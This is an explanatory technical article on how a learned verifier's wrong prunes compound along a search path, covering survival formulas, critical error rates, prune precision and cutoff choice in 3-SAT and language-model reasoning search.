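# How wrongly pruned branches compound with search depth, and how accurate a verifier must be

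## Search trees, learned verifiers and the two ways they err

Tree search methods solve a problem one decision at a time, going back to try a different choice when a sequence of choices fails. Constraint solvers, planners and theorem provers work this way. More recently, researchers have applied tree search to language models, which can extend several chains of reasoning in parallel and abandon those that look hopeless.

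Most search trees are far too large to visit in full, so the program needs a *verifier*, a model or program that judges partial solutions during the search, to decide which ones deserve more work. Many recent verifiers are neural networks trained on examples, and they make mistakes. One kind of mistake is to discard a partial solution that could still have succeeded. This becomes more serious with depth, because a path to a solution must pass every check, and its chance of surviving is the product of its chances at each one.

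### A small tree

3-SAT is a logic puzzle that asks for a setting of true-or-false variables under which every clause on a list holds. Each clause offers up to three alternatives, and at least one of them must be true. Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, give a small instance with three variables and four clauses:

- v₁ or v₂ or v₃
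- not v₁, or not v₂
- not v₁, or v₂, or not v₃
- v₁, or not v₂, or not v₃

Together the clauses allow exactly those settings in which one variable is true and the other two are false, so three of the eight possible settings are solutions. Suppose a program sets v₁ first, then v₃, then v₂. Before the last decision its tree looks like this:

- v₁ true: viable
  - v₃ true: dead
  - v₃ false: viable (v₂ false completes it)
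- v₁ false: viable
  - v₃ true: viable (v₂ false completes it)
  - v₃ false: viable (v₂ true completes it)

Each entry is a *state*, or partial solution. A state is *viable* if it can still lead to a full solution, and *dead* if it cannot. The dead state in this tree breaks no clause yet, but "not v₁, or not v₂" now requires v₂ to be false, while "not v₁, or v₂, or not v₃" requires it to be true. A program that checks only for broken clauses will search one step further before it detects the conflict.

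*Reactive verification* means recognising a contradiction that has already appeared, while *proactive verification* means predicting a dead end before one appears. Which kind a dead end requires depends on the solver. Phua and colleagues use a solver with unit propagation, a rule that assigns a variable whenever a clause leaves only one possible value for it. Once v₁ is true, the solver sets v₂ to false, and setting v₃ to true then immediately violates a clause. In a solver without that rule, recognising the same dead end would require proactive verification.

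A language model can search in much the same way. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 play the Game of 24, in which the player must make 24 from four numbers, using each once and only ordinary arithmetic. A state here is the problem plus the steps written so far. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, the step "13 − 9 = 4" leaves 4, 4 and 10, which is viable because 10 − 4 = 6 and 4 × 6 = 24. The step "4 + 9 = 13" leaves 10, 13 and 13, which cannot make 24.

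Neither example needs a verifier, since anyone can check every branch by hand. Search needs one when the tree is too large to check this way. If each state has b successors and solutions lie d decisions deep, the bottom level holds bᵈ states. The main test puzzles of Phua and colleagues have 50 variables, and so 2⁵⁰ full settings, or about 10¹⁵.

### From a score to a discarded branch

A verifier takes the problem and one partial solution and returns a verdict or a score. In the 3-SAT experiments, the verifier is part of a small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. The transformer reads the search state, which consists of the current settings, the values still open to each variable and the alternatives already tried. It then outputs either a new branch or an instruction to backtrack. Only the state should matter, because two routes to the same state leave the same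 continuations. But when Phua and colleagues gave an ordinary transformer, trained on full records of past searches, the same state with two different histories, it chose the same next action in only about 71 per cent of cases. Agreement rose to 100 per cent in a model that could not attend to earlier decisions.

The usual verifier for chains of reasoning is a *process reward model* (PRM), a learned model that scores intermediate steps. It takes the problem, the earlier steps and the newest step as input and outputs a number. An outcome reward model scores only finished answers (*STATe-of-Thoughts*, 2026). Yao and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to label each candidate in the Game of 24 "sure", "maybe" or "impossible" instead of training a separate model.

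All of these are estimates, because knowing for certain whether a state is viable requires knowing whether the rest of the puzzle has a solution, and at the root of the tree that is the original question.

The simplest way to turn a score into a decision is to set a threshold. The depth-first version of Tree of Thoughts drops a state and everything below it if the state's score does not exceed a fixed value. A threshold of 0.5 would discard a viable state that scores 0.4. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would keep that state, but also every dead state that scores between 0.3 and 0.5. Error rates therefore depend on both the verifier and the threshold. Sharon (2026) points out in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* that a threshold does not limit how many states survive, and may prune nothing if the scores are badly calibrated.

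A search can instead prune by rank. *Beam search* extends a fixed number k of partial solutions in parallel, scores all their extensions and keeps the best k. The tree then grows in proportion to k × d instead of bᵈ, but the search never returns to a state it has dropped. *Best-of-N* samples N complete chains independently and returns the one with the highest score. It never discards an unfinished chain, so the verifier can err only when choosing the final answer.

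A program can also postpone a doubtful state instead of deleting it. Stevens, Bulitko and Thue (2023), in *Solving Witness Triangle Puzzles Faster with an Automatically Learned Predicate*, trained a verifier to predict whether a partly drawn path through a grid puzzle could still become a solution. *Soft ordering* uses such a prediction only to sort the queue, so the search tries unpromising paths later but still reaches them if it runs long enough. *Hard pruning* deletes them for good. Stevens and colleagues proved that hard pruning still finds a solution whenever one exists, provided the verifier never discards a completable path. Their learned rule was short enough for a person to read, and they could prove that it met this condition. It made the search about six times faster than a hand-written rule did. Such a proof is rarely possible for a large neural network, so its error rate has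 to be measured.

### Four outcomes and two vocabularies

A state is either viable or dead, and the verifier either keeps or discards it, which gives four possible outcomes. Two research communities name these outcomes in opposite ways.

| State | Verdict | Outcome | Probability, given the state | Name in dead-end detection | Nearest name in most work on PRMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viable | Keep | Correct keep | 1 − α | True negative | True positive |
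| Viable | Discard | **False prune** | α | False positive | False negative |
| Dead | Keep | **Missed dead end** | β | False negative | False positive |
| Dead | Discard | Correct prune | 1 − β | True positive | True negative |

The *false-prune rate* α is the probability that the verifier discards a state, given that the state is viable. The *miss rate* β is the probability that it keeps a state, given that the state is dead. Neither depends directly on the *viable share* ρ, the fraction of states that are viable. The *prune precision*, the fraction of discarded states that are dead, does depend on it. In the 3-SAT tree, five of the six unfinished states are viable, so ρ is 5/6. If a verifier discards the dead state and also the viable state with v₁ and v₃ both false, then α is 1/5 and β is 0, but the prune precision is only 1/2 because just one of the two discarded states was dead.

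The path to each solution in that tree passes through two unfinished states that the verifier judges, so the *number of checks* M on the path is 2. *Path survival* is the event that the verifier falsely prunes neither state.

False prunes happen in practice. Yao and colleagues also tried their method on 20 small crosswords, where GPT-4 pruned any state in which it judged a remaining clue impossible to fill. Crosswords contain rare words, and GPT-4 mistook "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", for a misspelling of "agenda". With pruning, the search reached the full solution of 7 puzzles. Without pruning it reached only 4, but 3 of those were puzzles that the search with pruning had not solved within its 100-step limit. Pruning helped overall, but it probably also removed some branches that led to solutions.

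"False positive" has opposite meanings in work on dead-end detectors and PRMs because a detector flags dead states, whereas a PRM gives high scores to correct steps. Phua and colleagues and Stevens and colleagues both use the term for a false prune. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a wrong step that the model scores as correct. The Greek letters are also swapped, so α in that paper is the rate at which a reward model accepts wrong answers.

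Phua et al. and Agrawal et al. both conclude that false positives do more harm, but they use the term for opposite errors. Both can be right because their settings differ. The 3-SAT solver tests every complete assignment against the clauses, so a missed dead end wastes time but cannot produce a wrong answer. The theorem in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* concerns best-of-N, which has no such test, so a wrong answer that the reward model accepts may be the one returned, and drawing more samples does not fix this.

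### What a verifier may be estimating

A high score for a partial solution can mean that the latest step is correct, that the current model will probably finish successfully, or that a solution can still be reached, whether or not this model would find it. Only the last meaning matches the definition of a viable state, and Phua and colleagues use it as their target.

Work on language models is less settled on what the score of a process reward model (PRM) means. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, reserve the name PRM for models that score the current step, and call a model that predicts eventual success a value model. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) follows the same usage but notes that other authors define PRMs as value functions. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), for example, defines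 the score as the probability of a correct final answer given the steps so far. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, treat the score as an estimate of whether at least one continuation leads to a correct solution.

The Game of 24 shows how much these can differ. "4 + 9 = 13" is correct arithmetic but leads to a dead state. Suppose instead that a model working in free prose writes "13 − 9 = 5". The step is wrong, but a solution is still reachable because the next sentence may correct it. The model's chance of success depends on how often it notices the error, say in three continuations out of eight. A verifier of steps would reject the state, while a verifier of viability would keep it. A verifier of likely success would score it near 0.4 and keep or reject it depending on the threshold.

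The numbers in that example follow a common method for producing training labels. Zhang and colleagues let a model complete each partial solution eight times. The "soft" label is the share of completions that reach the right answer, here 3/8. The "hard" label is 1 if any of the eight does, and 0 otherwise. Hard labels come closer to viability, but they err in one direction, by marking some viable states as dead. If a model succeeds from some viable state 5 per cent of the time, all eight attempts fail with probability 0.95⁸, or about 0.66, so the hard label would be wrong about two times in three. A verifier trained on such labels could learn this error and make false prunes.

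In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) raise the opposite objection to these labels, that a wrong step can earn a high label because the model later corrected itself. They want labels to reflect whether a step is correct, so they count this as noise and treat self-corrected completions as failures. That makes sense for judging steps, but a search that discards states based on the resulting scores would be more likely to discard partial solutions that the model could have repaired.

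Whether a repaired chain counts as sound is itself a matter of convention. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), any extension of an erroneous chain stays erroneous. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) labels a later step correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, put both possibilities into one formula. Each step has a "break" probability of spoiling sound reasoning and a "repair" probability of mending unsound reasoning, and the probability p that the chain is sound after step t is

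pₜ = pₜ₋₁ × (1 − break) + (1 − pₜ₋₁) × repair.

With repair fixed at zero, an error is permanent and the formula reduces to the stricter convention.

The choice matters more for text than for 3-SAT. A 3-SAT state fixes its variables until the program backtracks, whereas a text can always continue with "that was wrong, start again". If every continuation counts and length is unlimited, no unfinished chain is dead, and every discard is a false prune. Cinquin and colleagues avoid this by requiring valid intermediate steps as well as a right answer. A limit on length or on the number of attempts would also separate dead chains from live ones. A language-model verifier's false-prune rate is well defined only under such a rule.

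## Why wrong prunes multiply along a path while missed dead ends add up

A depth-first solver that backtracks from a viable state does not return to it, so it loses every solution below that state, however good the verifier's later decisions are. A solver that keeps a dead state can still recover, because it will eventually run out of options there and backtrack. Phua and colleagues state this difference in two propositions, one for each kind of error.

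### The chance that a path survives

Take a search that would reach a solution along a certain path if the verifier never made a false prune. On the way, the solver asks the verifier about M viable states. Let α₁ be the probability of a false prune at the first of them, α₂ the probability at the second given that the first survived, and so on. By the chain rule of probability, the chance that several events all happen is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on down the list. Therefore

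path survival = (1 − α₁) × (1 − α₂) × (1 − α₃) × …

with one factor for each of the M checks. If the rate is the same at every check, this becomes (1 − α)ᴹ.

Even if a verifier wrongly prunes only 5 per cent of viable states, just 36 per cent of viable paths survive 20 checks. At 1 per cent, 82 per cent survive 20 checks and 37 per cent survive 100. For small α, the survival rate is close to e^(−αM), so it depends mainly on the product αM. The results for 5 per cent over 20 checks and 1 per cent over 100 are nearly the same because αM = 1 in both cases. To keep the survival rate constant on longer paths, α must shrink roughly in proportion to 1/M.

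The result applies to a single path, so the search may still succeed by another path if the puzzle has several solutions. It also requires hard pruning, because under soft ordering a wrong verdict on a viable state only delays the solution.

The result holds even if errors are dependent, because each αⱼ is conditional on the path having survived so far. Only the shortcut (1 − α)ᴹ requires a constant conditional rate, and a test set of separate states does not measure conditional rates.

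### Uneven and correlated errors

The survival rate given by the shortcut can be far from the true one. Suppose a verifier, asked about every state on every path, would wrongly reject 5 per cent of the states at each of 20 positions. Its measured α is the same however these errors are distributed across problems, but the share of paths that survive depends on the distribution. If all the errors fall on the same 5 per cent of problems, 95 per cent of paths survive. If each problem gets exactly one error, no paths survive. If the errors are independent, the share is the 36 per cent given above.

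For a given average rate of wrong prunes, a correct path is less likely to survive when the rate varies from check to check. Phua and colleagues prove this with the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, which implies that a product of factors with a fixed average is largest when the factors are equal. The effect is small when the rates differ moderately. Ten checks at a rate of 0 and ten at 0.1 give 35 per cent survival, against 36 per cent for twenty checks at 0.05. But if the verifier is perfect at nineteen checks and always wrong at the twentieth, the path is always pruned, even though the average rate is still 0.05.

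Uneven rates across problems have the opposite effect. If α is 0 on half the problems and 0.1 on the other half, all paths survive in the first half and 0.9²⁰, or 12 per cent, survive in the second. The average is 56 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for a uniform 0.05. This happens because (1 − α)ᴹ is a convex function of α, so lowering the rate on half the problems raises survival there by more than an equal increase lowers it on the other half.

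These two results are consistent because the chain rule also applies to the mixed set of problems. At the first check, the false-prune rate is 5 per cent. The problems on which the verifier errs then drop out faster, so by the twentieth check most of the remaining paths come from the easy half, and the false-prune rate has fallen to about 1.2 per cent. The average of the twenty conditional rates is 2.8 per cent.

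Verifiers' error rates do seem to vary from problem to problem. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, studied language models that judge finished answers. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the rate at which the judges accepted correct answers varied with the difficulty of the question, with a rank correlation of 0.54. A forecast that ignored this variation and used one pooled error rate overestimated the benefit of taking a majority of nine judge calls instead of a single call. With 16 candidate answers per question, the predicted gain was 7.3 percentage points and the actual gain was 3.3. These figures are for complete answers and do not carry over to partial solutions, but there is no obvious reason why error rates would be more uniform there.

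Phua and colleagues found that probabilities multiply in a similar way within a single check. They trained small transformers to decide whether a search had already visited all k children of a node, which requires retrieving k separate facts from the search record. The chance of getting all k right fell roughly as rᵏ, where r is the accuracy of one retrieval. The results did not follow this pattern at k = 128, which they attribute to correlated errors.

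### What a missed dead end costs

A search without false prunes finds a solution given unlimited time, however many dead ends the verifier misses, as with the grid-puzzle verifier of Stevens and colleagues. Missed dead ends add work, and the second proposition of Phua and colleagues gives an upper bound on how much.

When the verifier wrongly keeps a dead state that has no dead state above it, the search may explore everything below that state. With a perfect verifier, the search would turn back there. If the dead subtree contains n states, counting the one at the top, the miss causes at most n − 1 extra backtracks. No two of these subtrees overlap, because neither top lies below the other, so the total number of extra backtracks is at most the sum of these separate limits.

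Missed dead ends can still add up to an enormous amount of work. In a binary tree, a dead state with 30 levels below it has just over two billion descendants. The solver rarely has to visit them all, though, because the verifier checks each one the solver reaches and may prune the branch there.

Phua and colleagues do not calculate this saving, but it is easy to do for a binary tree in which the verifier misses each dead state independently with probability β. Let E be the average number of extra visits that follow one missed dead state. The solver visits both children, which are also dead. Each child costs one visit and, with probability β, a further E visits. So

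E = 2 × (1 + βE), which gives E = 2/(1 − 2β).

A miss then leads to 2.5 extra visits on average at β = 0.1, 4 at β = 0.25 and 100 at β = 0.49. The formula fails from β = 0.5 upwards, because each missed state leads to one or more further misses on average, and the total keeps growing until the search reaches the bottom of the tree. At β = 0.6 with 30 levels below, the average is about 2,400 visits. With b children per state, the formula becomes b/(1 − bβ) and the limit on β becomes 1/b, so a program that tries five next steps from each state needs a miss rate below 20 per cent.

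Comparing false prunes and missed dead ends at the same rate shows how their effects differ. Suppose a path has 20 checks, and at each the solver first visits a dead sibling of the state it needs. If β is 0.25 and α is 0, the verifier misses five of the 20 dead siblings on average. Each miss adds 4 visits, so the search makes about 60 visits instead of 40. If α is 0.25 and β is 0, the verifier leaves the whole path unpruned 0.3 per cent of the time.

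Real misses waste more search than this because they are unlikely to be independent. A dead state that looks promising probably has children that look promising too, and if the verifier accepts every state in the subtree, the solver explores all of it. For a given α, correlation therefore tends to help paths survive, but it also tends to make misses waste more search.

Time is also limited in practice, so a search that is still exploring a dead subtree at the deadline has failed, just as it would have if it had pruned the solution. In one of the 3-SAT experiments of Phua and colleagues, a solver turned back only after a contradiction had appeared, and so missed every earlier dead end. It solved only 51 per cent of the puzzles within its budget, although all of them had solutions, and used about 518 backtracks per solved puzzle. With a perfect detector of dead ends, the solver found a solution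 every time.

### When accepting a wrong step is the worse error

Much of the work on language models treats wrong acceptances as the worse error. The best-of-N theorem of Agrawal and colleagues gives the size of the damage when a verifier simply accepts or rejects each finished answer. Let p be the share of candidates that are correct, and let α and β now be the rates at which the verifier rejects correct answers and accepts wrong ones. With enough candidates, some answer will pass, and the chance that it is correct is

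p(1 − α) / [p(1 − α) + (1 − p)β].

If p is 0.3, α is 0 and β is 0.2, this equals 68 per cent, and drawing more samples does not raise it. If β is 0, it equals 100 per cent for any α below 1. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that wrong acceptances impose a ceiling, while wrong rejections only slow the search.

That is true of the two cases in the theorem, each of which sets one error to zero. When both errors occur, wrong rejections also lower the ceiling. Raising α from 0 to 0.5 in the example reduces it from 68 to 52 per cent, because fewer correct answers pass while just as many wrong ones do. The ceiling depends on the ratio β/(1 − α), so halving the acceptance rate of correct answers lowers it as much as doubling the acceptance rate of wrong ones.

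Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found such a ceiling in programming. They let models write solutions to short Python tasks until one passed the ordinary unit tests, then ran a much larger set of tests on it. Some programs passed the first set and failed the second. One was meant to return the positive numbers in a list but also converted them to integers. This error did not show up in the ordinary tests because they contained only integers. Weaker models produced more programs that passed only the ordinary tests, and several of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

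Repeated sampling also selects for hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues model this with easy and hard tasks, using rates they observed for Llama 3.1 8B. In their model, a program that passes on the first attempt is correct 84 per cent of the time, but one that passes only on the third is correct 42 per cent of the time, because most tasks whose first two programs are rejected are hard. The reverse happens on a search path, where passing many checks is a sign that the problem is easy for the verifier.

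This study cannot show which error is worse, however, because its tests only made the error of accepting wrong programs. Stroebl and colleagues excluded the tasks on which the ordinary tests rejected programs that the larger set accepted. They also limit their claim to verifiers that let wrong solutions through. They note that false rejections matter less with a proof checker, since the program can draw more proofs until a correct one passes.

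### What the search can undo

Besides the exact check on finished answers, 3-SAT search and best-of-N differ in whether a rejected candidate can be replaced. A 3-SAT variable has only two values, so if the verifier wrongly rejects one, the search can't draw a new value to replace it. A language model that samples answers can always produce another candidate.

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, analyse a procedure that relies on such redrawing. A generator writes a solution one step at a time. If the verifier rejects a step, the generator draws another. Accepted steps stay. They assume the generator always has some minimum chance of continuing a correct partial solution correctly, so a correct state is also viable.

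Suppose this chance is one half. Without a verifier, the generator gets 20 steps right in a row about once in a million attempts. With a perfect verifier, it needs two draws per step on average, or 40 for the whole solution. If the verifier rejects 5 per cent of correct steps, the average rises only to about 2.1 draws per step, and every finished solution is still correct. If it instead accepts 5 per cent of wrong steps, about 95 per cent of accepted steps are correct, and all 20 are correct only 38 per cent of the time.

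That is almost the same figure as the 36 per cent for false prunes in a backtracking search, but here the missed errors multiply and the false rejections add up. Errors compound when the procedure cannot undo the decision, so Balcan and colleagues recommend limiting missed errors more tightly than false rejections. Another remedy is to make acceptance reversible. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) proves, for one model of verifier error, that occasionally erasing text already written can stop errors from growing.

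A change that improves a verifier for one procedure can therefore make it worse for another. Agrawal and colleagues developed a training method, PRISM, to stop process reward models from accepting wrong steps. It trains the model to score a correct step above a wrong one that follows the same partial solution, rather than to label steps one at a time. On a benchmark of reasoning steps, the share of wrong steps the model accepted fell from 69.3 to 47.1 per cent, but the share of correct steps it rejected rose from 4.3 to 12.7 per cent. If a search permanently discarded every rejected step, and wrongly rejected correct steps at these rates at each of 20 checks, a correct path's chance of surviving would fall from 42 to 7 per cent.

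This comparison is only illustrative, because the benchmark labels steps as correct or wrong rather than states as viable or dead. PRISM also improved accuracy in the researchers' own beam-search tests, which do not apply a fixed threshold. But part of the training data could encourage false prunes. To get more wrong examples, Agrawal and colleagues took later steps from the same solution and presented them too early. Such a step may be true, and a partial solution containing it may still be viable. When they added these examples to the pairwise training, the share of correct steps rejected rose from 7.2 to 12.7 per cent.

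The chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. Iyengar gives an exact formula for a program that draws N candidates and submits one at random from those the verifier accepts, or fails if it accepts none. With a single attempt, the chance of success is p(1 − α). The rate of wrong acceptances has no effect, because the program fails on a wrong candidate whether or not the verifier accepts it. With many attempts, the chance approaches the ceiling above. The following figures use the formula with p = 0.3 and two invented verifiers.

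| Attempts | No verifier | Lenient (α = 0.05, β = 0.5) | Strict (α = 0.3, β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 28.5% | 21% |
| 2 | 30% | 39% | 36% |
| 4 | 30% | 44% | 55% |
| Unlimited | 30% | 45% | 75% |

Iyengar found the same pattern on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems. With one attempt per problem, filtering an agent's patches through a language-model verifier reduced success from 32.5 to 25.1 per cent, which implies that the verifier rejected about 23 per cent of the correct patches. A planning method that used a small labelled sample to set the verifier's threshold chose no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two attempts and a stricter one for four or more.

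More attempts compensate for false rejections only if a new candidate has a real chance of passing. If a verifier rejects every correct solution to one problem in ten, perhaps because it does not recognise the method those problems require, success cannot exceed 90 per cent however many attempts are made. Stroebl and colleagues mention this possibility but say it is unclear whether it arises in practice. Iyengar's data do show that verifiers can repeat the opposite mistake of accepting a wrong answer. Of 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems, a third passed at least six of eight language-model judges.

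## From path survival to a limit on the false-prune rate and on precision

A search that deletes states for good has one chance at each viable state, so its designer must decide how many correct paths it can afford to lose. Let q be the share that should survive. Setting (1 − α)ᴹ equal to q and solving for α gives the highest false-prune rate that meets this target:

critical α = 1 − q^(1/M), or about ln(1/q)/M.

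Phua and colleagues prove this as a proposition, for a false-prune rate that is the same at every check. The formula gives these critical rates:

| Checks on the path (M) | 90% of paths survive | 50% survive | 10% survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.05% | 6.7% | 21% |
| 20 | 0.53% | 3.4% | 11% |
| 50 | 0.21% | 1.4% | 4.5% |
| 100 | 0.11% | 0.69% | 2.3% |

For half of all paths to survive 20 checks, the verifier can discard at most about one viable state in 29, and for nine in ten to survive 100 checks, at most about one in 950. Doubling the number of checks roughly halves this limit on the false-prune rate. Raising the survival target from 50 to 90 per cent divides the limit by about 6.5, and raising it to 99 per cent divides it by another ten.

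A test on separate states cannot show that the false-prune rate stays constant along a path, but a cruder limit does not need this assumption. The chance of at least one false prune is at most the sum of the chances at each check. If the verifier would reject a share α of the viable states at each position, at least 1 − αM of the paths survive. Survival is therefore at least q for any α up to (1 − q)/M, however the errors cluster. For 20 checks and q = 0.9, this limit is 0.50 per cent, compared with 0.53 per cent if errors are independent, so a designer who wants high survival loses little by not assuming independence. For q = 0.5 the difference is larger, 2.5 per cent compared with 3.4.

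The number of checks is partly a design choice. Suppose a binary search with 20 levels runs its verifier only at every second level. M is then 10, and half the paths survive at an α of 6.7 per cent instead of 3.4. Checking less often also adds work on dead ends, because each missed dead state has four descendants at the next check instead of two. The miss rate above which wasted work keeps growing with depth therefore falls from 1/2 to 1/4. With five children per state, it falls from 20 to 4 per cent.

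### Whether the limit sharpens with depth

Phua and colleagues conclude from their proposition that the threshold "sharpens with more queries", which is true on an absolute scale. With 10 checks, survival falls from 90 to 10 per cent when α rises by 19.5 percentage points, but with 100 checks a rise of 2.2 points is enough. The slope of the survival curve at the critical rate grows roughly in proportion to M.

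The critical rate shrinks just as fast, however. The gap between the values of α that give 90 and 10 per cent survival is 2.9 times the half-survival rate at M = 10 and 3.1 times at M = 100, and it approaches ln 9/ln 2, or about 3.2, on longer paths. Whether the path has 10 checks or 100, α must rise about twentyfold to take survival from 90 to 10 per cent. Doubling α roughly squares the survival rate, so a path with a 50 per cent chance drops to about 25 per cent. Halving α raises it to about 71 per cent. These figures barely depend on depth, so a single path has no abrupt transition on the relative scale.

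Halving a verifier's error rate gives about the same benefit at any depth, provided the verifier started at the critical rate for that depth. But a measurement uncertainty of half a percentage point matters far more on long paths. If α is 6.7 per cent, give or take 0.5 points, survival over 10 checks is between 47 and 53 per cent. If α is 0.7 per cent with the same uncertainty, survival over 100 checks is between 30 and 82 per cent.

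### Prune precision depends on the mix of states

Prune precision may seem a natural way to state the requirement, since it is the fraction of discarded states that really were dead. Of all the states put to the verifier, a share (1 − ρ)(1 − β) are dead and discarded, and a share ρα are viable and discarded. Therefore

prune precision = (1 − ρ)(1 − β) / [(1 − ρ)(1 − β) + ρα].

Path survival depends on α and M, but precision also depends on the viable share ρ and the miss rate β. The table below sets β to 0. Its second column gives the precision of a verifier that loses half of all paths over 20 checks. The last two columns are calculated from a precision of 95 per cent.

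| Viable share (ρ) | Precision at α = 3.4% | α at 95% precision | Survival over 20 checks at that α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 77% | 0.58% | 89% |
| 50% | 97% | 5.3% | 34% |
| 10% | 99.6% | 47% | 0.0003% |

So no single precision figure can serve as a threshold. A precision of 95 per cent can mean that nearly all paths survive or that almost none do. When only one state in ten is viable, even a verifier that discards states at random has a precision of 90 per cent. Missing dead ends also lowers precision, although it never removes a solution. With a viable share of 90 per cent and α at 3.4 per cent, raising β from 0 to 0.5 lowers precision from 77 to 62 per cent.

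The viable share varies between problems. Phua and colleagues built a test set of search states in which the verifier only had to recognise contradictions that had already appeared, and they counted every other state as viable. By that definition, 91 per cent of their 3-SAT states were viable. The share was 63 per cent in graph colouring, where the solver must give neighbouring points of a network different colours. A verifier that had an α of 3.4 per cent and missed no dead states would have a precision of 73 per cent on the 3-SAT states and 95 per cent on the graph-colouring states. The viable share also depends on the solver, because a solver that makes better choices visits fewer dead states.

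Phua and colleagues also prefer α to precision for this reason. In one of their experiments, the solver found solutions to 96 per cent of the puzzles at a precision of only 65 per cent.

The false-prune rate is also easier to measure than precision. Every state on the way to a known solution is viable, so a set of solved problems supplies the test states. Measuring precision requires finding out whether each discarded state was dead, which may take an exhaustive search below it. If a verifier makes no false prunes on n independently drawn viable states, α is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n) with 95 per cent confidence. At that confidence, showing that α is below 3.4 per cent takes at least 87 states, and showing that nine in ten paths would survive takes at least 569 states for 20 checks and 2,844 for 100. Problems with known solutions may be easier than the ones the search will face, in which case the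 measured rate will be too low.

### When pruning is worth using at all

A search that can start again does not need to succeed on its first run, and a much higher false-prune rate may still save work overall. Suppose a full search costs C₀ and a run with pruning costs C₁ on average. If a pruned run fails, the program starts again, and assume for now that the verifier makes a fresh set of errors each time. The program then needs 1/(1 − α)ᴹ runs on average, so pruning is cheaper if C₁/(1 − α)ᴹ is less than C₀. This means that

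α < 1 − (C₁/C₀)^(1/M).

This is the formula for the critical rate, with C₁/C₀ in place of q. If a pruned run takes a thousandth as much work as a full search, pruning is worthwhile as long as more than one run in a thousand succeeds. The upper limit on α is then 29 per cent with 20 checks and 6.7 per cent with 100.

But longer paths usually bring larger savings. In a binary tree with one solution at depth M, a full search visits about 2ᴹ states on average, while a search with a perfect verifier visits at most 2M. Using these counts as a rough guide, the break-even false-prune rate is 40 per cent at M = 20 and 47 per cent at M = 100. It approaches 50 per cent instead of falling to zero because the saving grows exponentially with depth, which offsets the exponential fall in the path's chance of survival. A search close to break-even would still take about as long as a full search, so this limit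 only rules out verifiers that make the search slower. It also applies only to problems that have a solution, since a search that sometimes makes false prunes cannot prove that none exists.

The calculation fails if the verifier repeats its errors. A neural network with fixed weights normally gives the same input the same score every time, so a restart that goes through the same states loses the same path. Suppose α is 5 per cent and there are 20 checks, with errors independent from state to state. If errors were also independent between restarts, the program would need 2.8 runs on average. If the errors repeat, the program solves 36 per cent of problems on the first run and never solves the other 64 per cent.

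Reaching the state by a different route may not help either. A verifier that ignores earlier decisions, like the restricted transformer of Phua and colleagues, gives a state the same verdict regardless of the route taken to it, so any wrong verdict is permanent.

Using several verifiers only partly solves the problem. In data that Iyengar analysed, a language-model judge picked at random rejected 6.9 per cent of correct answers to a set of mathematics problems. The majority verdict from nine such calls still rejected 4.5 per cent. If the errors had been independent, the rate would have fallen to about 0.02 per cent. A solver could also set its variables in a different order after a restart, so that the verifier judges different states. This helps more if the errors come from particular states than if they come from the problem as a whole.

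Another option is to run the pruned search once and do a full search if it fails. With a survival rate of s, the average work is C₁ + (1 − s)C₀, which is less than C₀ whenever s is greater than C₁/C₀. This is the same break-even condition as before, and it holds even if the verifier always repeats its errors. But the possible gain is much smaller. At 36 per cent survival, the program still needs a full search in 64 per cent of cases, so it saves at most about a third of the work. For the 50-variable puzzles of Phua and colleagues, a plain search through all 2⁵⁰ settings would not be a practical fallback.

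### Choosing a cutoff

The quickest way to lower α is usually to make the cutoff on the verifier's score more lenient, which also raises β. A *receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve* shows this trade-off by plotting 1 − α against β for every possible cutoff. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen viable state scores higher than a randomly chosen dead one. It equals 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for one no better than chance.

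A good ranking does not guarantee a good cutoff. On graph colouring, the transformer that Phua and colleagues restricted to the current state had an area under the curve of 1.000. With the cutoff at a backtracking probability of 0.5, it made no false prunes but missed about 97 per cent of the contradictions. A lower cutoff would have caught nearly all of them with almost no false prunes.

When the scores overlap, the cutoff has to favour one kind of error over the other. If a hypothetical verifier's scores for viable and dead states follow bell curves of equal width, with centres two standard deviations apart, the area under its ROC curve is 0.92.

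| Aim of the cutoff | α | β | Survival over 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | 16% | 16% | 3% |
| Half of 20-check paths survive | 3.4% | 43% | 50% |
| 90% of 20-check paths survive | 0.53% | 71% | 90% |
| 90% of 100-check paths survive | 0.11% | 86% | 98% |

If half the states are viable, the first cutoff makes the fewest errors in total but loses almost every path. The last two cutoffs protect the path but miss more than half of the dead states, so in a binary tree wasted work keeps growing with depth, even if the misses are independent. To keep β below 50 per cent while 90 per cent of 20-check paths survive, the centres would have to be about 2.6 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an area of 0.96. With 100 checks and five children per state, keeping β below the required 20 per cent at the same survival rate would take a separation of 3.9 standard deviations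 and an area of 0.997.

Phua and colleagues found the same asymmetry when they varied the cutoff of a small neural network that looked for dead ends in 3-SAT. More cautious cutoffs worsened results only gradually, while aggressive ones reduced the share of puzzles solved to nearly zero.

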